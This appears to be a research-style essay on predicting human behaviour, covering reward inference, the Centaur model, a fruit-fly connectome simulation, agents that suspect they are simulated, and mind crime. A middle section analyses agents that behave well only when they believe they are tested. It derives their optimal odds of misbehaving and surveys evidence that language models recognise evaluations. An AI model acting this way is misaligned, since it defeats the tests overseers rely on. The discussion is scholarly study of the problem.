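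A second test used a simulated four-legged robot that had been trained to run, then had its two front legs disabled and shrunk. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59. When the robot practised with the inferred reward, it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130. Practising with the true reward scored 316. On the intact robot, copying had done at least as well as inferring a reward (1,359 against 1,239), so inferring the reward was an advantage only after the robot's body changed.

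On another simulated runner, a reward restricted to situations scored 892, against 1,839 for an unrestricted one. The restriction also rules out some ordinary human motives. For example, a reward for being on the ward by nine can't represent the nurse at the tram stop disliking walking itself. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the restriction too strict. They let the reward depend on actions as well, but express situations and actions in a learned code that keeps as little information as possible about how the training environment works.

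Another solution is to watch the person in several environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose, since demonstrations are hard to collect. Their method first goes through all the available environments to estimate the reward roughly, then picks those that most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They report that it needs far fewer demonstrations. For the nurse, this would mean watching her on a day of heavy rain or a day with no taxis rather than on a tenth ordinary morning.

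### A language model fitted to ten million choices

Unlike economists and designers of reward-learning methods, who start from goals, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from behaviour in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks, and called the collection Psych-101. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. To create their model, Centaur, they trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and the session so far. Training kept the original parameters fixed and fitted an added set 0.15% as large.

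Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and compared three predictors on them. The loss below, converted from natural logarithms, is the average number of bits needed to encode a choice.

| Predictor | Bits per choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.63 |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.81 |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.84 |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because it could adapt to each person's earlier choices, while each specialised model used a single set of parameters for all participants. Psychologists usually fit specialised models to each participant separately.

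The other tests used experiments missing from the training data. Psych-101 contains a planning task about spaceships, and a new study used the same task with a story about magic carpets. Centaur's prediction error on the new version was 0.74 bits per choice, compared with 0.88 for the specialised model. A gambling task with three options was a harder test, because the closest task in training had two. Centaur's error was 0.61 bits and the specialised model's was 1.41, not much better than the 1.58 bits expected from random guessing. Centaur also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had left logical reasoning out of the training data.

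Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to respond. People tend to respond more slowly when a choice is more uncertain, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the specialised models. Response times can therefore be partly predicted without emulations, although timing had seemed to be one of their strengths because they reproduce the steps of thinking.

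Centaur's added parameters alone number about 105 million, or 1.7 billion bits at 16 bits each. Compared with plain Llama, they save about 0.2 bits per choice, or roughly two million bits over the whole collection. A learner with a simplicity prior would therefore reject them if it had to write them out. It could instead recompute them from the choices it had already seen, but that would take about five days on one high-end processor, as long as the original training.

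### Predicting the next choice and simulating a participant

Centaur's headline results measure how well it predicts a person's next choice from their real choices so far. Forecasting behaviour under a new policy is harder because there are no real choices yet, so the model has to continue from its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that a model can do the first task well and the second poorly.

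Suppose a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often for the first 50 turns, and the second pays out more often after that. She notices and switches on turn 56. A model that always expects her to repeat her last choice predicts 98 of her 99 later choices correctly. If the model gives repetition a probability of 98/99, its average log loss is only 0.08 bits per choice. But when it generates each choice from its own previous one, it switches at random about once every 99 turns, whatever the machines pay.

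Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in this way on a similar task, in which the better machine paid out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Centaur reversed its choices only weakly after the payouts changed, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training predicted the next choice less well but reversed more strongly. Both models were compared with simulated learners, so the result is more direct evidence that Centaur fails to adapt than that it fails to resemble people.

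In their second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur's own choices didn't show this effect. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported human-like results, with an average reward of 54.1 against 52.8 for people and a similar tendency to explore uncertain options. The two groups compared different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in Centaur's training data, a specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting the next choice and generating whole sessions.

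In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information from Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had done best. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two, so the sequence alone must carry a good deal of information that those models miss, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. When Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, Centaur still predicted human choices.

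Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur exploits superficial patterns and does not understand the instructions. The J test is weaker evidence for this than the other tests. Centaur's task was to predict a participant, and the participant in the record did not always press J, so a good predictor should have disregarded the instruction to do so. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than with any of the altered inputs, which suggests that it uses the instructions to some extent. Liu and Ding add that their results do not invalidate the general approach.

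Other critics doubt that accurate prediction amounts to a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Pirolli notes that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an early draft but toned the claim down for publication. The published version leaves turning the model into a theory for future research. Binz and colleagues had not replied to Live Science when it covered the criticism in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

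Models trained on recorded choices are also weak at reproducing limits on human ability that rarely affect those choices. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports tests by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly recall about seven. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found that people and current AI agents can be reliably told apart by how they carry out a task, even when they perform equally well.

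Centaur is also a limited stand-in for a particular person because it learns about her only from her choices in the current session. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101's participants come mostly from rich Western societies and that the dataset neglects information such as age and personality, which they suggest would let a model capture individual differences.

### The wiring of a fly's brain

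A flexible model fitted to the choices of healthy people has little basis for predicting what happens when some of their neurons stop working. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built a model that can predict such effects for the fruit fly, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). It uses a map of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections in the adult fly's central brain. Other researchers had made the map from electron microscope images.

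The simulation covers 127,400 neurons and treats them all alike. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, depending on the chemical it releases and in proportion to the number of connections. The voltage drifts back to rest unless more signals arrive. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the numbers from earlier measurements and left only one to be adjusted, the strength of a single connection.

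Such a model takes many bits to describe, even though almost nothing in it is fitted to behaviour. Naming one of 127,400 neurons takes 17 bits, so listing the targets of 50 million connections takes up to 850 million bits. Shiu and colleagues got this wiring from microscope images, but a learner that only watched flies would have to infer all of it from their behaviour.

Researchers simulated a fly tasting sugar by making its sugar-sensing neurons fire. Activity reached a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in every run, but in only one run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. They then switched simulated neurons on or off one at a time and tested many of the resulting predictions on living flies, using light to activate or silence the same cells.

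| Intervention | Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate each of 106 cell types | 11 types raise the proboscis | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Silence 6 types while the fly tastes water | Proboscis response falls | It fell for 5 |
| Silence 5 other types that respond to water | No fall | No fall for 4 |
| Activate a poorly understood group of taste neurons (Ir94e) | Suppresses the response to weak sugar but not fully to strong sugar | Both confirmed |

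The last prediction is the most impressive, because earlier work had suggested that these taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The model's 95% accuracy in the first row is less impressive, because most cell types have no effect on the proboscis and a forecast of "no effect" for all 106 would have been right 87% of the time. Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, 84% did.

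Another test used a circuit for grooming the antennae. One group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 connections to a grooming neuron, and another has 103. The model predicted that only the second group would excite the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The likely reason, which a count of direct connections would miss, is that the first group also excites three neurons that seem to inhibit the grooming neuron.

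The model's errors point to features it leaves out. All its neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. In the fly, activating one such neuron does raise the proboscis, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron that is normally active. The model also leaves out signalling by neuropeptides, chemicals that spread beyond a single connection. It failed on a cell type that matters for feeding, and a further experiment suggested that this cell type depends on neuropeptides. The model also omits the shapes of neurons, direct electrical links between cells, and internal states such as hunger. Shiu and colleagues report that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads.

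### Which change calls for which model

A model of the nurse's goal can predict what she will do when her options change. In the earlier example, walking was worth one unit more than the alternatives, and she walked on 90% of mornings with a cancelled tram. Suppose the hospital starts paying for taxis, which makes a taxi worth two units more than before. With β still at 3.3, the Boltzmann rule predicts that she takes a taxi on 96% of these mornings. A rule fitted to her past choices still predicts a taxi on only 3.3% of them.

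Each morning of taxis reduces the fitted rule's lead over the goal-based model by about 4.9 bits, so a learner that had given it a lead of 20 bits would abandon the rule after five such mornings. But the hospital needed the forecast before it offered to pay. Weights based on past data are a poor guide to which theory to trust after a change, unless the past data include similar changes.

The goal-based model has trouble predicting what the nurse will do after taking a sedative. She still wants to be on the ward by nine, and she has the same options. Halving β would cut the predicted chance that she walks from 90% to 63%, but her goal doesn't determine how much to lower β, or whether she will choose at random or simply stand there. Data on other sedated people could help predict this. If nobody has taken the drug before, the forecast has to be based on what the drug does in the brain.

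| Change | Goal-based model | Model fitted to behaviour | Model of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis become free | Recomputes the choice | Works if the data include similar offers | Needs the brain's response to the offer |
| A different nurse, same options | Needs her goal | Works well | Needs her brain |
| A broken ankle | Recomputes with a higher cost of walking | Works if the data include injuries | Adds little |
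| A new sedative | Doesn't know the effect | Has no data | Works if it includes what the drug acts on |

The simulated robot that lost the use of its front legs is similar to the case of the broken ankle. The damage changed what its actions did but not its ability to learn, so it could find a new way to run. An injury to the part of the brain that plans would be different. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the change affects the person's circumstances, including her body, or how she decides.

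A detailed simulation can also predict behaviour less well than a goal-based model under a new incentive. The rule "a hungry fly eats sugar, and a full one doesn't" predicts what happens after a meal. The simulation of 127,400 neurons leaves out hunger, so its user has to know beforehand how strongly a full fly's taste neurons respond. The simulation also includes only some of the mechanisms through which drugs act. It can represent a drug that silences a known cell type, but not one that works mainly by changing neuropeptide signals.

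How far a model can predict beyond the conditions already observed depends on its training data. In principle, a flexible model trained on people under hundreds of different policies could learn how behaviour depends on the policy, which is the relationship that Lucas wanted economists to estimate. Psych-101 contains many kinds of reward and task, which may explain why Centaur handled a third gambling option. But Centaur's weak reversals show that varied data doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt when it runs on its own.

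### New incentives and systematic mistakes

Lucas assumed that people respond to a new policy by making the decisions that are best for them. If people make systematic mistakes, a goal-based model with the right goal can still predict the wrong response.

The dieter discussed earlier, who discounts hyperbolically, eats the cake in the kitchen although five days before she sincerely intended to decline it. An observer who knows how much she values both options but assumes that she discounts at a constant rate can match her choice in the kitchen by supposing that the rate is steep. If the canteen then makes everyone order dessert five days ahead, the observer's model still predicts that she orders cake, because the added delay shrinks both values by the same factor. The hyperbolic model correctly predicts that she orders none. The models have different planners, although they share the same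 goal and both fit everything she did in the kitchen.

A reanalysis by Binz and colleagues provides some evidence of such mistakes in real choices. Participants chose between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A mixture of two shortcuts fitted their choices better than a standard model in which people weight every rating by the expert's reliability. The shortcuts were counting the positive ratings and following the most reliable expert who rated one product above the other.

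Suppose four independent experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first three prefer product A and the fourth prefers B, so a careful chooser picks A. Then the fourth expert gets a new test and is right 99% of the time. In log-odds, the first three add up to 4.4 in favour of A and the fourth gives 4.6 in favour of B, so the careful chooser switches to B. A person who follows the most reliable expert also switches, but a person who counts positive ratings stays with A. A forecast for a real person depends on how much she uses each shortcut, which can't be inferred from her goal of buying the better product.

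Binz and colleagues found the mixture with the help of Centaur. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its explanation was that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert preferred it, so the researchers replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two shortcuts.

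The strict rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7 on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A formula with a few parameters thus matched a network with 70 billion on this experiment, once the network's predictions had revealed which errors were predictable. The data came from fewer than 100 people choosing under one set of incentives. Neither the formula's score nor Centaur's shows whether the same weights would hold if the experts' reliability changed, as in the example above.

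## Simulated people who might notice they are simulated

A model of a person always runs inside a predictor, while the person does not, and a forecast has to allow for this difference. Goal-based models and emulations can both mislead if the modelled agent suspects that it is inside a predictor and acts on that suspicion. Even a very small goal-based model can have this problem.

### One belief is enough

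In a constructed example, an agent gains 1 by behaving well. If it defects, it gains 10 if its world is real and loses 10 if its world is a simulation. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in a simulation. Defecting is then worth

$$10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$$

This is more than 1 only if *p* is below 0.45, so an agent with *p* at 0.3 defects and one with *p* at 0.6 behaves well. The model consists of three payoffs and one probability, and the probability takes about seven bits to write down to the nearest hundredth. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about software, noting that programmers could easily build an agent that reasons about whether it is in a simulation, for example by hard-coding this reasoning into a simple set of rules.

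A system can detect that it is being tested without having anything like a mind. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars behave differently during them than on the road.

In the constructed example, the belief matters only because the agent loses something by defecting in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues assume agents that care only about the real world. If nothing in the real world depends on what such an agent does in a simulation, it defects whenever *p* is below 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends defining a tested agent's goal in terms of the simulated world. That agent would gain 10 by defecting in the simulation too, so it would defect whatever it believed, and the test would reveal this.

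### Who sets the belief

Suppose the agent starts with *p* at 0.2 and then gets one clue, such as whether a shop sign looks the same at a second glance. The clue is right 85% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, a clue that points to a simulation raises *p* to 0.59, and one that points to reality lowers it to 0.04. The agent behaves well in the first case and defects in the second. The real agent gets a clue that points to reality 85% of the time, so it defects that often.

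A modeller can handle this belief in three ways.

| How the model treats *p* | Forecast chance of defection | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller fixes it at 0.2 | 100% | 85% |
| The modelled agent updates on clues from the simulation | 15% | 85% |
| The modelled agent updates on the clues its real counterpart would get | 85% | 85% |

All three models are equally coarse. The one whose simulated agent updates on clues from the simulation gives a bad forecast because that agent reasons correctly from evidence the real agent seldom sees. An emulation of the agent's brain would make the same mistake if it received the same clues. The forecast therefore depends more here on where the agent's belief comes from than on how finely the model represents the agent.

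More detail can make the belief harder for the modeller to control. In the small model, he can find *p* and fix it. In an emulation, the belief may be spread over many patterns of activity that nobody has labelled, so he may not know what to change.

An emulation also needs richer surroundings than a simple program does, and these are harder to fake. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors who each submit a program to a trusted third party. Each program receives a list of numbers and outputs a donation of up to $100,000. The researchers are confident that, if the set-up has no security flaws, no such program could tell a simulated run from the real one. If the programs had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banking systems. An emulated nurse at a tram stop needs a street, a sky and other passengers, and any of them might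 look wrong to her.

A learner that favours short theories that fit the data would usually leave *p* out of its model of the nurse, because the variable adds bits without making her record easier to predict. The learner may still model beliefs about being watched, since people change their behaviour when they think someone is checking. A planner that can predict drivers slowing down for speed cameras already handles such beliefs, so giving it a belief about being simulated would take few extra bits.

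### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, provide the mathematics for a modeller that tracks another agent's beliefs. They call their models interactive POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the planner cannot see the state of the world directly and holds probabilities about it. In the interactive version, the planner also holds probabilities about the other agent's beliefs, and updates them as follows (with the other agent's goal and senses held fixed):

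$$b_i'(s',b_j') \propto \sum_{s,\,b_j} b_i(s,b_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid b_j)\,T(s' \mid s,a)\,O_i(o_i \mid s',a) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s',a)\,\tau(b_j' \mid b_j,a_j,o_j)$$

*i* is the modeller and *j* is the modelled agent. The modeller assigns probabilities *b_i* to the state of the world *s* and the agent's belief *b_j*. *T* is the probability that the joint actions *a* change the state to *s'*, and *O_i* and *O_j* are the probabilities of what each then observes. The last term, τ, is 1 if the agent's reasoning would turn its old belief into the new one, and 0 otherwise. The modeller works out what the agent probably did, what it probably saw and what it would conclude from that.

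Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that nobody can change another agent's beliefs except by changing what it observes. A modeller who fixes *p* at 0.2 drops this assumption. A modeller who lets the agent update on clues from the simulation keeps the agent's reasoning but puts the wrong state of the world into *O_j*. The accurate forecast in the table comes from using the real world as the state in the formula.

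A game illustrates the method. Two players each face two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and locates the growl correctly 85% of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger's position is drawn afresh, so earlier growls may no longer show where it is. A player who treats the other as random noise cannot learn from experience how the other behaves. A player who models the other's beliefs does at least as well, and usually better.

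Agents can also have beliefs about other agents' beliefs. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. "This world is a simulation" can be a fact about the world, so the agent with the 0.45 threshold needs only level 0 to consider it. It needs higher levels to reason about what the predictor expects of it and how the predictor would react.

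This takes a lot of computation if the agent considers many possible models of the other at each level. With ten models per level, an agent at level 3 has to solve on the order of 1,000 planning problems. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses a simpler scheme in which the computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels. If the number of levels is unlimited, the optimal choice is in general impossible to compute exactly, but an agent with a limit may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

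Level-*k* models from economics are even simpler. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game in which players ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on down to 11. In the original experiments, a mixture of levels 0 to 3 and random choosers best explained people's choices. Picking one of ten levels takes 3.3 bits, so a model can contain several layers of "she thinks that I think" and stay very short.

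### Working out the odds of being tested

An agent can also form its belief from what it knows about the testing procedure, without seeing any clues. Kovarik and colleagues consider two AI agents that watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. The simulated agents watch a further simulation, and so on, but each time there is a chance that the device refuses to run another. If each simulation goes ahead with probability *q*, an agent about to act should give the probability

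$$P(n \text{ levels deep}) = q^n(1-q)$$

to being *n* simulations away from reality. With a 1% chance of refusal, it gives a 99% probability to being in a simulation, which can make cooperation worthwhile. The agent with the 0.45 threshold would behave well whenever *q* was above 0.45.

The calculation is less clear when the agent forgets its tests. Suppose a test comes before the real decision in 85% of cases, and the agent cannot tell the two apart. One method, called thirding after the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, counts every occasion on which the agent might be deciding. There are 0.85 tests on average for each real decision, so *p* is 0.85/1.85, or 0.46. Halfing instead splits the probability of each course of events equally among the occasions within it, so *p* is 0.85/2, or 0.43. An agent that uses thirding therefore behaves well and one that uses halfing defects, although they have the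 same goal and the same facts.

Tewolde and colleagues work out what a forgetful agent should do if it can choose its odds of misbehaving in advance. Their agent gets 10 for misbehaving in the real world and 1 for behaving well there, but nothing if it misbehaves in any test. Suppose the tester decides before each test, with probability 4/5, to run it, and runs at most two. If the agent behaves well with probability *x* on every occasion, its expected payoff is

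$$(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x^2)(10 - 9x)$$

The best value of *x* is about 0.55, which earns 2.43, compared with 2 for always misbehaving and 1 for always behaving well. Misbehaviour then reaches the real world in about 22% of cases, compared with all cases when there are no tests. The tests help both by catching the agent before it is released and by making it behave better. Both effects depend on the agent being unable to recognise a test.

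### Language models that recognise tests

In 2024, Laine and co-authors published the Situational Awareness Dataset, an early test of situational awareness in language models. The dataset has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). In one category, the model must judge whether a short text comes from a test or from ordinary use.

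*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this last ability in 12 models. The models read 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and answered questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family. A 2025 benchmark with different records and questions reported scores of up to 0.83.

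The measurements depend on which model wrote the record and which questions are asked. The model that wrote a record of ordinary use accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed, and every model tested rated records written by Claude models as most like ordinary use. Questions that worked well for one model could work barely better than guessing for another, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions separately for each model. They regard the results as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

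Whether a model thinks about tests without being asked is a separate question. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end. These percentages come from different tests and cannot be compared directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in the paper's environments. That rate is a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

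Some evidence suggests that this recognition affects behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing real depends on what it does.

### The system and the character

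These measurements concern the system that makes the predictions, not the beliefs of a person represented inside its world model. A language model asked to predict the nurse's next move might correctly recognize that the question is part of a test, while the nurse it describes assumes the tram stop is real. A model could also write a convincing character who discovers that her town is a simulation without recognizing anything about its own situation.

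The two kinds of awareness also cause different errors. A system that recognises a test may give its examiners better answers than it gives ordinary users, even if its model of the nurse never changes. The forecast of the nurse's behaviour is wrong if the represented nurse becomes suspicious, whether or not the system recognises that it is being tested. LawZero, the organisation behind the Scientist AI proposal, claims that its system lacks situational awareness, but this alone would not determine what the people in its theories believe.

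The model's awareness of being evaluated could still affect how it simulates the nurse. A researcher could check this by asking for the same forecast twice, keeping the nurse's surroundings the same and adding signs of an evaluation, such as a scoring rubric, to only one prompt. If the predicted chance that she walks drops from 90% to 70%, the signs of evaluation have affected the forecast. The researcher could also use the model's activations. Li and colleagues cite studies that found signals of evaluation awareness there, and others in which altering such signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. If altering them also changed what the nurse does, the model would be mixing its own situation with hers.

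The worlds described by short theories of physics under the universal prior differ from both cases, because their inhabitants use their own evidence to form beliefs about whether they are simulated, and nobody writes those beliefs into them.

### Could a simulated person suffer?

An accurate model of the nurse believes that she is a real person at a real tram stop, because the nurse believes this. That does not rule out suffering inside the model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for moral harm that an AI does through its own computations, for example by containing conscious beings in pain. The harm would occur even if the AI never affected anything outside its computer.

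Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how ordinary prediction could create simulated people. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. Similarly, the best predictions of an unhappy man called Fred may come from computations that resemble his thinking. A learner might run thousands or millions of hypotheses about Fred and delete those that fit badly. If each hypothesis were a person, running them could create suffering and deleting them could be killing. These simulated people could outnumber real ones, since 1,000 detailed hypotheses about each of eight billion people would make eight trillion.

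The argument that such a model could suffer usually relies on functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states, whatever the system is made of. The nurse's pain from her blister interrupts her thoughts, makes her shift her weight, sours her mood and stays in her memory. Functionalists would say that an emulation that reproduces all of these relations is in pain. They support this by imagining that a surgeon replaces the nurse's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. She would behave and describe her pain the same way throughout, and it is hard to say at which chip the pain would stop.

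Kovarik and colleagues list three well-known objections:

- John Searle's Chinese Room describes a man who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, and his critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man and rulebook.
- Philosophers can imagine a "zombie" that matches a person in every physical respect but has no experience. If such a being is possible, functional organisation does not guarantee experience. Functionalists answer that being able to imagine something does not make it possible.
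- Triviality arguments hold that almost any object, such as a wall, can count as running almost any program if someone matches its states to the program's steps in a suitable way. Running a program would then be too common to explain consciousness. A common reply is to count only objects that would also have gone through the right steps on other inputs, which rules out the wall.

If any of these objections is correct, a faithful emulation on an ordinary computer might contain nobody who can suffer. None of them is generally accepted, so a developer cannot rely on them to show that emulations are harmless.

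In the Boltzmann model, a small penalty on walking represents the nurse's blister. This penalty reproduces only a little of what pain does, and most functionalists would not count it as pain. A version of functionalism that defined pain as any state that causes avoidance would count it, but would also count a thermostat's response to cold. Similarly, the agent with the 0.45 threshold can suspect that it is in a simulation, but nothing in it plays the other roles of fear or distress.

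Models of intermediate detail are harder to judge. Arbital suggests that an efficient predictor would probably not simulate one exact Fred, but might model a range of possible Freds at once and represent some parts of his mind only in summary. That computation might still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious, even if it matched no particular human. Simplifying the model prevents this only if it removes the details that consciousness depends on, and nobody knows which details those are.

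Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test, called a nonperson predicate, that examines a program and returns either "not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It must also clear some good models of people, because a test that always returned "don't know" would be useless. Arbital explains why this is difficult. A rule that cleared every simulation of gravity, for example, would fail if someone arranged enormous masses into a working computer and ran a person on it. An AI that could not use the obvious models of people might also settle on a strange alternative that happened to be conscious. A commenter adds that the test cannot run the program and ask it how it feels, because by then any harm has already happened.

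Another option is to restrict the AI to a narrow class of agent models that people are fairly sure cannot be conscious. Arbital suggests that some important tasks may not require detailed models of human minds. The restricted models would be less accurate wherever the detail matters, as it did for the fly with silenced neurons.

In the comments on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano disputes that avoiding mind crime is so hard. He expects that an AI with even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views could tell that Yudkowsky would object to a literal simulation of himself, and could ask people about borderline cases. Yudkowsky replies that learning to accurately predict his answers to deep philosophical questions might itself involve simulating trillions of versions of him. They disagree about whether a system can predict a person's considered moral judgements from a learned summary of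 his views or must run something close to his thinking.

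## Models that add detail only when a question needs it

A world model can represent a person in more detail for some questions than for others. For example, it can store a goal-based model of a nurse and simulate her reasoning only when an answer depends on it. Goal-based models are enough to forecast how many nurses will be late on a snowy morning, but predicting whether one of them will report a colleague's mistake may require a much more detailed simulation.

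This arrangement saves computing time but not description length, because the system must either store the longer theory or be able to write it when a question needs it. The model a learner runs can also differ from the one it believes. A learner could give nearly all its posterior weight to an emulation and still answer most questions with the goal-based model, because the two give the same answers there.

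### Value minus cost

A simple rule for choosing a representation *m* is to maximise the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of computing it:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \left[\,V(m) - C(m)\,\right]$$

*V(m)* is what the decision achieves in the real world, not what *m* predicts it will achieve. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people follow this rule when planning a route through a maze. In their model, a person keeps only some of the obstacles in mind. Each obstacle she includes and each step she takes in the actual maze lowers her score by one.

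Suppose the best route takes 12 steps. Forgetting a wall near the start adds four steps, and forgetting a block in a far corner adds none. If each step and each obstacle kept in mind lowers the score by one point, a person who keeps both in mind scores −14, one who keeps neither scores −16, and one who keeps only the wall gets the best score, −13.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues split the 84 obstacles by whether the model would probably include them, and separately by whether their average awareness rating was high or low. The two splits had a correlation of 0.52. Other participants could see the obstacles only until their first move, so they had to plan in advance. The model still predicted their ratings.

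People could also become aware of obstacles by looking at a maze or walking through it. To test this, some people waited for a red dot to appear while viewing the same patterns for as long as the planners had, and others followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model's predictions still helped explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues accounted for both groups. In another version, people had to hover over obstacles to reveal them, and they tended to reveal the ones the model would include and look at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten rival predictors, including distance from the route and the by-products of ordinary search. On each of nine measures, dropping the model's predictions worsened the fit the most or second most.

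The experiments don't show how people find a good simplification. To compute the ideal one, Ho and colleagues planned with all 128 subsets of the seven obstacles and tried each plan in the full maze. This takes far more computation than planning once with every obstacle included, so a world model that chose its level of detail this way would save no computation. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a procedure that needs less. Their model starts simulating immediately, looks ahead along the simulated path, and adds an object only when the path seems likely to meet it. It makes useful predictions while including only a small subset of the objects.

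These results also help a goal-based model predict mistakes. If people leave obstacles that seem irrelevant out of their mental maps, the model can use a few more bits to plan on the same simplified map and predict which wall someone will walk into.

### Adding mental states one at a time

AutoToM, a system that Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *AutoToM*, applies a similar rule to questions about other people's minds. It receives a story and a question such as "Where does Mary think the ball is?" and uses a language model for each step:

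1. It extracts what an observer could see, such as the person's actions, and proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question.
2. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state, estimates how probable each is, and combines these estimates by Bayes' theorem.
3. It scores the result. If the score is too low, it tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind, and keeps the addition that helps most.
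4. If no addition helps enough, it includes an earlier moment of the story and repeats the process.

The score for a model *M* and a question *q* is

$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - 0.02\,|M|$$

*X* is what the observer sees, |*M*| is the number of hidden mental states, and *H* is the entropy of the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. AutoToM stops once the score reaches −0.693.

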